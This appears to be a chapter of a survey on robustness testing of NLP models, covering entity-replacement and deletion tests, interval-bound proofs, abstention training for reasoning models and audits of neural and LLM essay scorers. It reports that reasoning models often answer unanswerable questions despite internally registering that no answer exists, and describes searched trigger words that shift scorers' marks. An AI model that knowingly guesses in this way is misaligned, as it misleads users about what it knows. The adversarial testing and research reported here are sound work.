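Welbl and colleagues retrained BERT on questions in which they had replaced a named entity, with "no answer" as the correct response. In one version, they chose the replacements at random. In the other, called adversarial training, they searched for replacements that did not change the current model's answer. The table shows the results on SQuAD 2.0, including error rates for replacement entities not used in retraining.

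| Training | Undersensitivity error rate | Error rate, new entities | F1, answerable questions | F1, unanswerable questions | F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.7% | 51.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Random replacements | 18.9% | 20.7% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Searched replacements | 28.3% | 23.8% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Random replacements reduced undersensitivity the most, but they also lowered F1 on answerable questions by 4.9 points. Overall F1 did not change because F1 on unanswerable questions rose by 4.7 points and the test set has about equal numbers of each. A developer whose users mostly ask answerable questions might prefer the searched replacements, which lowered F1 on those questions by only 0.7 points. On NewsQA, however, random replacements lowered the error rate from 37.3% to 20.8% without reducing F1 on answerable questions, while searched replacements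 lowered F1 on them by 2.7 points.

Random replacements worked better than searched ones, which is surprising because the searched ones target the model's actual weaknesses. Welbl and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the searched questions. If so, it did not overfit to particular entities, because its error rate was lower on new ones. Another possible reason is that the training search was much weaker than the test search, with one round and 32 substitutes instead of six rounds and 256. It also produced training examples only from questions where it succeeded, whereas random replacement can use any question that names an entity. Finally, a search for replacements that keep the model's answer will tend to find ones that leave the question answerable, which training then wrongly labels unanswerable. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

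The model may also have learned a shortcut: abstain whenever the question names something the passage doesn't mention. Testing with the new entities can't rule this out, because they are usually missing from the passage too. The shortcut could also explain the loss on answerable questions, since some of them use a different name for a person or place than the passage does. A better test would swap in an entity from the same passage. In the Super Bowl example, replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" changes the right answer from Stanford to San Jose State, and the shortcut wouldn't help a model find the new answer.

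Two other results suggest that the model learned something more general. In one experiment, the training passages contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question, but the test passages contained several. Adding random replacements to training raised F1 from 48.0 to 58.9 for numbers, from 58.2 to 65.6 for dates and from 63.1 to 66.6 for people. This recovered between a quarter and a third of the F1 lost to the biased training data. With a different division of the data, the gain was 10.0 points for numbers but only 2.4 for dates and 0.3 for people.

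Retraining with random replacements also raised F1 on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences from 66.0 to 70.3. That attack tests oversensitivity, so in this case a remedy for undersensitivity also reduced oversensitivity, as expected from Jia and Liang's explanation of the attack.

### Training on examples with a new right answer

Abstaining is the wrong response when an edited question has a new answer. Counterfactual training data cover this case by pairing a slightly edited input with its new answer. People wrote the early datasets by hand, but *COFFEQA* (2026) uses a language model. Given a passage, a question and a target answer, the model edits the passage to support the target and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, it might edit the passage about Fort Caroline to say that the Spanish renamed the fort "San Pedro".

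A model that has memorized "San Mateo" would get this example wrong and learn to rely on the passage. But the question is the same in both versions, so the model could answer both by copying whatever name follows "renamed", without using the words "Fort Caroline". To teach a model to use the question's words, a developer also needs to train it on different questions about the same passage.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) gives a reason language models need such data. They learn mostly from questions about the world as it is, so their training data contains few examples of how an answer depends on a premise. When someone changes the premise, the model has to interpret the change and then work out its consequences.

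For tables, developers can train on edits that don't change the answer. If Neural Programmer's developers shuffled the rows during training, picking the top row would rarely give the right answer, so the loss would favour "max" on the correct column. But shuffling rows wouldn't stop the network from choosing programs based on column names.

### Proving that deletions cannot raise confidence

A search can miss failures, because a 14-word sentence has 16,383 possible deletions of one or more words. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, tried to cover all of them with a mathematical proof. They studied models that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first one, called the premise. The property to prove is

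P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x)

for every x′ made by deleting words from the premise, where ŷ is the model's original prediction. This is a modest requirement, but the model often violated it. In a fifth of the SNLI test examples, it was possible to delete at least 78% of the premise without lowering the model's confidence.

Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces single numbers inside the network with intervals:

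1. Find a lower and an upper limit for each number under all possible deletions.
2. Carry these limits through the next layer. For the upper limit of a weighted sum, use the upper limits of numbers with positive weights and the lower limits of numbers with negative weights.
3. Repeat until the last layer, which gives an upper limit on the probability of ŷ. If this limit is below the original probability, no deletion can raise the model's confidence.

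The proof can fail even when the property holds, because the method treats the intervals as independent. Suppose a and b each stand for a different word, with a value of 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is deleted, and the network computes h = a − b and then s = h + b. Since s always equals a, no deletion can raise it above its original value of 1. But the intervals are −1 to 1 for h and −1 to 2 for s, so the method can't exclude a value of 2.

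The method took 3 seconds for 300 examples, while beam search took 505 seconds. Developers can also use it in training, by penalising the model when the upper limit exceeds the original probability. The table compares this with other training methods. "Proved" is the percentage of all test examples where the model predicted correctly and the proof succeeded. "None found" is the percentage where the model predicted correctly and beam search found no violation. MNLI is a more varied dataset than SNLI for the same task.

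| Training | SNLI accuracy | SNLI proved | SNLI none found | MNLI accuracy | MNLI proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 60.0 | 7.8 |
| Random deletions | 76.4 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 62.0 | 1.9 |
| Searched deletions | 76.1 | 5.5 | 23.8 | 58.7 | 0.5 |
| Entropy | 77.3 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 60.7 | 8.8 |
| Intervals | 75.5 | 18.4 | 19.3 | 45.0 | 17.4 |

Training with intervals gave by far the most proofs, but it still left most examples unproved and lowered accuracy on MNLI by 15 points. It also may not have produced the model for which the property holds most often. In short SNLI examples, where the researchers could check every deletion, the prediction was right and the property held 31.9% of the time after training on searched deletions, but only 20.7% after training with intervals. The interval method could prove only 5.1% of examples for the model trained on searched deletions.

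Searched deletions worked better than random ones, unlike in the experiment with replaced entities. One likely reason is that a random entity usually makes a question unanswerable, whereas a random deletion rarely removes a combination of words whose absence raises the model's confidence.

A successful proof guarantees little about whether the model understands the text. A model that ignored the premise would satisfy the property, because no deletion would change its output. The guarantee also covers only deletions from one input. *CERT-ED* (2024) points out a similar limit in proofs for word substitutions, which no longer hold once a single word is inserted. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used intervals against oversensitivity in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, to prove that small substitutions leave a prediction unchanged.

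All the proofs about deletion concern the decomposable attention model, a small network that compares the words of the two sentences. Extending them to BERT would be difficult because BERT splits words into pieces and the intervals widen with every layer. The intervals would widen even more in current language models, which are much deeper.

### Whether reducing one failure increases the other

Training a model to ignore harmless edits can also teach it to ignore edits that matter. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) tested this on MNLI by replacing words with synonyms, which should leave the right answer the same, and with antonyms, which should usually change it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

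| Model | Training | Accuracy | Oversensitive to synonyms | Undersensitive to antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT | Random synonyms | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT | Searched synonyms | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| BERT | Synonyms and antonyms | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa | Standard | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa | Random synonyms | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa | Searched synonyms | 87.0 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
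| RoBERTa | Synonyms and antonyms | 87.4 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

Retraining with random synonyms greatly reduced oversensitivity but made both models more undersensitive, probably because the "synonyms" were words with similar embeddings. Words with opposite meanings, such as "maximum" and "minimum", can also have similar embeddings, so a model that learns to keep its answer after every such substitution will sometimes keep it when the meaning has changed.

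In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a handwritten-digit model that was proven to keep the right answer on 87% of test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. They found changes within that limit that turned one digit into another. On their hand-made examples, the model agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the same answer for images that now showed a different digit. They also prove that finding a distance measure that always puts inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different ones is as hard as solving the task.

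The trade-off isn't inevitable, however. Searched synonyms reduced oversensitivity by more than a third in both models and hardly affected undersensitivity. Chen and colleagues' own method, which uses synonyms and antonyms together, reduced both failures. Let xₛ be the input with synonyms, xₐ the input with an antonym, and d the distance between the model's internal representations of two inputs. The version in the table adds the loss

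max(0, d(x, xₛ) + m − d(x, xₐ)).

This loss is zero only when the antonym moves the representation at least m further than the synonyms do. However, training with it left the model more oversensitive than training on random synonyms alone did.

These rates are approximate because some antonyms don't change the right answer. For example, changing "great" weather to "bad" weather may not matter if the rest of the sentence says everyone should go outside. The training and test antonyms also came from the same dictionary, so the models may have learned to handle antonyms without becoming more sensitive to meaning in general. When Chen and colleagues tested negation instead, training on random synonyms increased undersensitivity on a dataset of paired questions but had no significant effect on MNLI. An auditor should therefore repeat the tests for both failures after any retraining and include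 kinds of edit that the training did not use.

### Training language models to abstain

Many current language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct final answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that if a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing is never worse than abstaining. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with versions without reasoning training, and found that the reasoning models abstained from unanswerable questions 24% less on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often register internally that a problem has no solution but answer anyway. Part of the problem may therefore be what training rewards, rather than a failure to notice missing information.

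A simple remedy is to add unanswerable problems to the training data and reward the model for responding "I don't know" to them. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, replaced 10% of the mathematics problems in the training data with versions that lacked a necessary fact or had another flaw that made them unanswerable. On one human-labelled test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 8% of the unanswerable problems after ordinary training and 85% after training with the altered problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and stayed at 72% on MATH-500. A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters barely learned to abstain.

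The larger model also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, although its training contained only mathematics. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to recognize unanswerable questions carried over to other subjects. But their tests included no answerable factual questions, so the model may instead have become reluctant to answer any factual question.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tested for this side effect and tried to limit it. For an unanswerable question, their model earns 0.3 for abstaining and 1 if it also correctly explains what is missing. For an answerable question, it earns 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −k for abstaining. Let p be the chance that a question is unanswerable, and c the model's chance of being right if it is answerable. If the model can explain what is missing, abstaining earns more on average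 when

p > (c + k) / (1 + c + k).

For c = 0.5, the threshold is 33% with no penalty and 60% with k = 1. The penalty should therefore make the model less cautious, and the results for a 3-billion-parameter model match this prediction.

| Version of the model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: also explained what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
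| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Trained with them, k = 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Trained with them, k = 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But the same training without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. *Honesty over Accuracy* likewise found that models trained with different penalties for wrong answers suited different levels of risk.

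Prompting achieved much of the same effect without retraining, so it is a sensible first step for developers. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the original model abstained on 59.2% of unanswerable questions and 23.2% of answerable ones. But *Honesty over Accuracy* found that telling frontier models about a large penalty for wrong answers rarely made them abstain, so examples may work better than warnings.

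Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on one benchmark not used in training, and from 82.3% to 91.4% on another. These gains are much smaller than the gain on the researchers' own test, which draws on the same sources as the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) summarises earlier findings that abstention learned from example responses often does not carry over to other subjects, and that later fine-tuning can erode it. A model that passes after retraining may therefore fail again once its developers fine-tune it for another purpose.

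## Applying the tests to neural essay scorers

A neural scorer is a neural network that marks a piece of writing, such as an essay or a short answer. An auditor can delete words, replace words and make harmless edits, just as with a question-answering model, but the results are harder to interpret because a mark can move by any amount, instead of just changing or staying the same as an answer does. The auditor therefore has to judge how far each edit should have moved the mark. For example, an essay with its sentences in random order deserves a lower mark, but nobody can say exactly how much lower.

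### The essays and the measure of agreement

Most of the early audits used essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition. American students in grades 7 to 10 wrote the 12,978 essays in response to eight prompts, and two people marked each essay.

| Essay prompts | Type | Essays | Average length | Range of marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Argument | 3,583 | 350 words | 2–12 and 1–6 |
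| 3 to 6 | Response to a reading passage | 7,103 | 150 words | 0–3 (3 and 4), 0–4 (5 and 6) |
| 7 | Story | 1,569 | 250 words | 0–30 |
| 8 | Story | 723 | 650 words | 0–60 |

Developers usually judge a scorer by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement with human marks that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)².

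Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays with human mark i and machine mark j, Eᵢⱼ is the number we expect if the two sets of marks are unrelated, and N is the number of possible marks. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose four essays have human marks of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the scorer gives them 0, 1, 2 and 2, QWK is 0.875. If it gives them 0, 1, 2 and 0, it still makes only one error, but QWK falls to 0.1.

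Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* that QWK doesn't measure whether a scorer is oversensitive or undersensitive. Test accuracy has the same limitation.

### Splitting a mark among the words

Parekh and colleagues computed IG attributions for two scorers, SkipFlow and a memory network. The same group added a third, based on BERT, in a longer version of the study, *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021). SkipFlow, a network designed to capture how an essay's ideas connect, has an average QWK of 0.764. The memory network compares each essay with stored examples of every mark and has a QWK of 0.78. The third scorer converts BERT's representation of the essay into a mark and has a QWK of 0.74. The researchers tested each scorer on 100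 essays per prompt.

Both versions of the study assume that the attributions divide the whole mark among the words, which is correct only if an empty essay scores zero. This assumption fails for the memory network even on prompt 7, where zero is a possible mark. Removing every word lowered that network's marks by an average of 20% of the range, or 6 points out of 30. An essay with 18 points would therefore keep about 12 after losing all its words, and its attributions would account for only a third of its mark.

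The three scorers relied on different parts of the text. For an essay about whether libraries should remove offensive books, SkipFlow gave no weight to anything after roughly the first 30%. The memory network's attributions covered the whole essay but were highest for words like "to", "of" and "are", while "libraries" and "shelves" counted against the essay. With BERT, most of the attribution went to the markers that the software adds at the start and end of every text. These markers are the same in every essay, so an auditor can't use their attributions to see which part of the writing earned the grade.

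### Deleting the words with the lowest attributions

Singla and colleagues deleted words from the essays, starting with those that had the lowest attributions. The BERT scorer kept 95% of its original QWK with a quarter of the words deleted, and the other two scorers did so with even more deleted. However, QWK is a lenient measure for this test because a uniform fall in marks barely lowers it. Suppose human and machine marks on a 30-point scale have the same average and a standard deviation of 5 points each. Taking 1.5 points off every machine mark would then lower QWK by only about 4%.

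The changes in the marks are more informative. The table gives the average fall on prompt 7 as a percentage of the 30-point range.

| Words deleted | SkipFlow | Memory network | BERT scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1% | 5% |
| 60% | 26% | 8% | 14.8% |
| 80% | 29.9% | 15% | 22% |

Removing a fifth of an essay's words lowered its score by 3.3 points with SkipFlow and 1.5 with BERT, but only 0.3 with the memory network. Part of the reason is that the memory network's scores have little room to fall, since removing every word lowers them by just 6 points. But 0.3 is only a twentieth of that, so the network was undersensitive even relative to its own range.

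The two versions of the study disagree on some of these results. In the earlier version, Parekh and colleagues reported that deleting a fifth of the words lowered SkipFlow's marks by 1%, while the later version reports 11%. For the memory network, the earlier version says that 20% of the words could be deleted without changing the mark by more than 1%, while the later version gives 40%. The later version has no result for deleting exactly 40%, but essays rebuilt from the top 60% of words lost about 1% of the range on balance, which roughly supports the higher figure.

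SkipFlow also gave conflicting results when essays were rebuilt from the words with the highest attributions. An essay rebuilt from its top 80% of words should be identical to one that has lost the bottom 20%, but SkipFlow lowered the marks of 96% of essays in the deletion test and raised the marks of 65% in the rebuilding test. Parekh and colleagues note that attributions change after every edit, which could explain the difference if they recomputed the attributions each time. The size of SkipFlow's reaction is uncertain until someone repeats the experiment.

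Both versions also cite earlier work in which deleting a similar number of words at random lowered the memory network's marks by 20%. The number deleted at random can't be close to both 20% and 40% of the words. An auditor should repeat the comparison by deleting low-scoring words from one copy of each essay and the same number of random words from another.

### Whether the scorers treat essays as bags of words

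Shuffling an essay's sentences changed the marks by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for the memory network and 3% for BERT, and about half of the marks that changed went up. In one example, the researchers kept only the 40% of words with the highest attributions and put them in random order. The three scorers gave these scrambled words 26, 15 and 5 points out of 30, compared with 25, 16 and 4 for the originals.

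Singla and colleagues conclude that the scorers behave like bag-of-words models, in which a mark depends on which words occur but not on their order. This fits the memory network best. SkipFlow isn't a bag-of-words model, because shuffling an essay changed its marks. But the marks were as likely to rise as to fall, so the change doesn't show that SkipFlow detects disorganisation. SkipFlow relies on the opening of the essay, which shuffling replaces with a different one.

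Later evidence counts against the claim for BERT. In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) trained BERT to score essays by learners of English. Swapping some of the words in half of the sentences lowered its scores by an average of 1.26 on a scale of 1 to 5, while shuffling all of an essay's sentences lowered them by only 0.01. The scorer therefore depended heavily on word order within sentences but hardly at all on sentence order.

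The two studies used different essays and different BERT scorers, so both sets of results may be right. Language tests give higher marks for correct grammar, so a scorer trained on those marks can lower its error by learning normal word order. In both studies, BERT was undersensitive to the organisation of an essay.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that IG may give so much weight to common words and markers because it doesn't address interactions between words. IG's scores include the effects of these interactions but don't show them separately. The shuffling test avoids this problem because it measures the essay marks directly.

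### False facts

Singla and colleagues tested whether the scorers detect false statements, using altered essays from Kabra and colleagues' test suite. One was a story about patience with the claim that the world is flat added at the start. The addition raised SkipFlow's score for the story from 24 to 25 and BERT's from 21 to 22, while the memory network's score stayed at 18.

The attributions depended heavily on the statement's position. When SkipFlow and the memory network scored essays that began with a false statement, about 70% of the statement's words were in the top fifth of the essay's words by attribution. When the statement came at the end, 30% were, not far above the 20% expected by chance.

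These results show that the scorers did not check facts, but they don't show that the extra point was awarded because the added sentence was false. A sentence saying that the world is round might have earned it too. Kabra and colleagues' suite also contains essays with added true statements, so an auditor can compare the two. They found that adding unrelated material raised marks on average, even when it amounted to 25% of an essay. The presence of extra text may therefore have affected the score more than its content did.

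### What human raters recommended

Singla and colleagues asked two experts in language testing to compare altered essays with the originals, using 50 examples from the undersensitivity tests and 50 with trigger words. The experts said whether the mark should change and in which direction. They agreed that the mark should fall for every essay altered by deletion, shuffling or falsification. When the researchers replaced words with similar ones, the experts recommended a lower mark in 78% of cases. The neural scorers changed their marks by 2.4% to 9.8% on average after these replacements.

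The experts did not give marks, so their judgements show which way a score should move but not by how much. Kabra and colleagues provide an estimate from 200 human raters, who always gave the altered essay a lower mark than the original, by about 3 to 4 points on a scale of 1 to 10. The neural scorers' average changes ranged from a 2-point fall to a 1-point rise.

This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The raters knew the original essay's mark when they marked the altered one, which made the damage obvious, whereas the scorers judged each essay alone. A fairer test would mix altered essays with ordinary ones and use raters who don't know that any have been altered. The gap would probably shrink but not vanish, since an essay missing a quarter of its words is noticeably broken even without the original.

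### Trigger words

Trigger words shift a scorer's mark on most of the essays they are added to. They reveal oversensitivity because a few stray words should make little difference to an essay's mark. Singla and colleagues used an automated search to find triggers for each scorer, some to raise marks and others to lower them. The table gives the percentage of essays whose marks moved in the intended direction after the researchers added three words.

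| Essay prompt | SkipFlow, raised / lowered | Memory network, raised / lowered | BERT, raised / lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 / 43 | 67 / 38 | 71 / 53 |
| 4 | 100 / 14 | 89 / 15 | 89 / 31 |
| 6 | 86 / 40 | 86 / 40 | 66 / 27 |
| 7 | 56 / 81 | 60 / 80 | 55 / 77 |
| 8 | 43 / 75 | 41 / 70 | 46 / 61 |

The paper's text makes stronger claims than these figures support. It says that three or five words fooled the models more than 95% of the time, and elsewhere that three words changed the marks of about 99% of essays. In the table, only one of the 30 figures for three-word triggers reaches 95%, and only three of the 30 for five-word triggers do. On average, three words raised marks in 68% of cases and lowered them in 50%. With 20 words the averages were 88% and 68%, but 20 words is a lot to add to a 150-word essay. The journal version, under the same title (Kumar, Parekh and colleagues, 2023),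 still gives a figure of about 95% in its abstract.

The stronger claims may come from prompts that the table leaves out. On prompt 5, one three-word trigger raised SkipFlow's score for every essay, by an average of half the full range. This is a severe failure, but the paper describes the trigger as a change of less than 1% to a 350-word essay, which doesn't fit prompt 5, where essays average 150 words.

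Percentages are also hard to interpret without a control. Almost any addition moves a network's output slightly, and if the output is equally likely to rise or fall, three random words will "succeed" about half the time in either direction. By this standard, the triggers meant to raise marks on prompt 8 did not work. An auditor should add random words to the same essays and compare both the size and the direction of the changes.

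Triggers from one prompt often worked on others. Singla and colleagues give the success rate of these transfers as about 80% in one part of their paper and 95% in another. The published example used 20-word triggers from prompt 5 on prompt 4, where marks were especially easy to raise, so it may not be typical.

**The explanation by correlation.** Singla and colleagues argue that the scorers learned accidental links between words and marks. If a rare word happens to occur mostly in essays with top marks, a network may learn to reward it. They measured these links with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

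PMI(w, g) = log [p(w, g) / (p(w) p(g))].

Here p(w) is the share of essays that contain the word w, p(g) is the share that received mark g, and p(w, g) is the share with both. PMI is positive if the word and the mark occur together more often than they would by chance.

The paper contradicts itself about the result. It says that trigger words occur unusually often with certain marks, which means a high PMI, but also that the most harmful triggers have the lowest PMI with the marks they affect most. The listed values are all positive, from 0.75 to 3.28, which fits the first statement.

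Positive values are weak evidence, though, because rare words can have a high PMI by chance. Suppose 5% of essays received a mark of 0, and a word appears only in one of those essays. Using natural logarithms, its PMI is log(1/0.05) = 3.0, the highest possible value for that mark. The listed words include misspellings such as "conclution", which are probably rare. The explanation is plausible, but a proper test would compare the triggers with equally rare words. Another test would be to retrain the scorer without the essays that contain a trigger word and check whether the trigger still works.

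The trigger words received about three times the attribution of ordinary words, a difference that Singla and colleagues used to build a detector.

### Rare words and essay length

Les Perelman, a critic of automatic scoring, has argued that scorers reward obscure vocabulary. He and his colleagues wrote the BABEL generator, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of difficult words, and a commercial scorer gave its essays high marks. Parekh and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about rare words. In 15 BABEL essays, the memory network gave negative attributions to words like "legerdemain" and "propinquity" and positive ones to common words like "celebration".

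This is weak evidence against Perelman's claim because it comes from a handful of nonsense essays and one network, not the commercial scorer that Perelman tested. The nonsense essays also did well overall. One received 22 points out of 30 from SkipFlow and 18 from the memory network, so however much the rare words lowered its score, the scorers did not detect that it was meaningless.

A better test is to change the vocabulary of real essays. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo correct essays and rewrite them in more elaborate language. On the 1-to-5 scale, this raised BERT's marks by 0.42 and those of Llama 3 70B, a general language model, by 1.19. The result fits Perelman's view better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rare words because the rewriting also made the sentences more complex. The marking guidelines for these essays reward both, so some increase was appropriate.

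Length is another possible cue. Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, found an average correlation of 0.70 between length and mark in the ASAP essays, and 0.59 in essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. They then modified a simple network that averages its outputs over all the words in an essay. The modified network divides the sum of the outputs by the average essay length for the prompt instead, so longer essays can produce larger values. This raised QWK on ASAP from 0.736 to 0.766, about the same as SkipFlow's, but made almost no difference on TOEFL.

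Jeon and Strube suggest that length may therefore explain some of the success of more complicated scorers. However, about 70% of the gain on ASAP came from prompt 8, the one prompt where length and marks were only weakly correlated. Good essays also tend to be longer because developing an argument takes space, so a correlation with length is not a fault in itself. An auditor can test whether a scorer rewards length itself by adding text that contributes nothing and checking whether the mark rises.

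### Language models as graders

General language models can mark essays from written instructions, without training on thousands of marked examples, but early results were poor. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), ChatGPT gave the essays on ASAP's first prompt an average of 1.90 on a scale of 1 to 6, while the human raters averaged about 4.3.

Agreement has since improved in some settings. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that language models scored Estonian exam essays about as accurately and consistently as people. But *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) summarises reviews that found the best agreement on standard public essay collections and much weaker agreement on real classroom tasks. One possible reason is that the models' training data included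 the public essays or discussions of them.

Agreement does not show whether these graders respond properly to edits. Wang and colleagues applied the same edits to BERT-type scorers and to language models that received instructions but no marked examples. The table shows QWK on the unedited TOEFL essays and the average change in marks, on a scale of 1 to 5, after three edits that should lower the mark.

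| Model | QWK | Spelling errors added | Words swapped within sentences | All sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.736 | −0.92 | −1.26 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | 0.739 | −0.79 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.408 | −0.76 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.380 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.390 | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.19 |

The scorers that agreed best with people were the least sensitive to sentence order, so a developer who chose by QWK alone would have picked one that ignores an essay's organisation. Wang and colleagues report that further training on a few hundred marked essays brought GPT-3.5's agreement with people close to BERT's, and that GPT-3.5 kept its sensitivity.

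But the language models' advantage was modest. Shuffling every sentence lowered an essay's score by less than half a point, even with GPT-3.5. On a second set of essays, by school students learning English, scores fell by only 0.18 with GPT-3.5 and 0.10 with RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues did not ask people to mark the shuffled essays, so we don't know how much the scores should have fallen.

They also asked GPT-4 Turbo for written feedback on the original and edited essays. From the feedback alone, annotators could detect the edit in 80% of cases when words had changed places, but in only 20% when the whole essay was in random order. A student who relied on this feedback might learn about grammatical errors but not about a lack of structure.

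In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a newer system, in which GPT-5-series models identify relevant features in a student's answer and a simple statistical model converts them into a mark from 1 to 5. The answers average 54 words and describe what the student would do in a difficult situation, such as a conflict in a group project. The test measures skills like collaboration, so spelling and style should not affect the mark. The table gives the average mark for 545 answers before and after each edit.

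| Edit | Average mark |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Answer repeated in full | 2.82 |
| Sentence added that names the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Description of the situation added | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 |
| Random errors in 50% of characters | 1.70 |
| Answer paired with another question about the same skill | 2.38 |
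| Answer paired with a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Padding the answers did not raise their marks, even when it made them 77% longer. Repeating the whole answer slightly lowered the mark, but in an earlier study cited by Walsh and Ivan, it raised the marks given by an older type of scorer by 0.93 on a scale of 1 to 6. These are good results, and so is the small effect of spelling errors, since text with errors in 30% of its characters is barely legible.

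The results for off-topic answers are less reassuring. The original answers averaged 2.11 points above the minimum mark of 1. Answers to the wrong question about the same skill still averaged 1.38 points above it, or 65% as much. A student could therefore memorise a good answer about collaboration and earn much of the same credit on any question about collaboration. The system looks somewhat undersensitive here, because an answer that does not address the situation gives little evidence of how the student would handle it. Walsh and Ivan regard the penalty as appropriate, however, and some credit may be fair if the answer shows the skill.

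The stock phrase is a mild counterpart to trigger words, since it raised the average mark by only 0.17 points and gives some relevant information about the student's approach. The standard deviation of the marks also fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that the phrase helped weak answers more than strong ones. Walsh and Ivan tried just one phrase, which they wrote themselves, whereas Singla and colleagues searched for the most effective words. A similar search might find phrases with a much larger effect.

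Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only their own system. They report averages, in which large changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as the experiments with paraphrased questions showed. An auditor should also publish how many individual marks changed by a full point or more, and how much marks vary when the system scores the same answer twice.

Harmless rewording can also test these graders. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) edited students' answers and measured how well a language model's grades still matched the correct ones. Paraphrasing had almost no effect, while typos, scanning errors and irrelevant extra words made the grades less accurate. Automatic synonym replacement did the most damage. In the two failures the paper examines, the model rejected a correct answer after the replacement changed its meaning or broke its grammar.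 Some of the apparent oversensitivity was therefore a reasonable reaction to a faulty edit, and auditors need to check edited answers as carefully as edited questions.

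## Deciding whether a scorer can be used where scores matter

Singla and colleagues point out that marks from automatic scorers are used in decisions about university admission, jobs and visas. A one-point error may do little harm in classroom feedback, but at the pass mark it can deprive someone of a university place. Before a testing body uses automatic marks for such decisions, it needs to know whether they measure the right skill, how often an error would change the decision, what happens when people try to exploit the scorer, and who would notice a fault.

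### Reliability and validity

Developers usually defend a scorer by reporting its agreement with human raters on ordinary essays, but this doesn't establish what the scorer measures. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results across time, people and situations, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A program that awards one point for every 50 words always gives the same essay the same mark, but it is not a valid measure of how well someone argues. It might still agree fairly well with human raters, who tend to give longer essays higher marks.

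That agreement can disappear once people know how the scorer works. If candidates learn that length earns points, weak writers will pad their essays, and length will stop indicating quality. The QWK from the original test would then overstate how well the scorer works. The way the early neural scorers reacted to trigger words and scrambled text suggests that candidates could have exploited those scorers similarly. A testing body therefore has to test the scorer on essays written to fool it as well as on ordinary ones.

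Human marks are also an imperfect standard. In *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*, Gaudeau (2025) criticises the habit of averaging several raters' marks into one "gold" mark. If three raters give one essay 3, 3 and 3 and another 1, 3 and 5, both averages are 3, and a scorer that outputs 3 looks equally right both times. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026), ten expert tutors marked school stories, and differences between tutors accounted for 6.8% of the variation in marks. A testing body should therefore report both how well two human raters agree with each other and how well the machine agrees with them.

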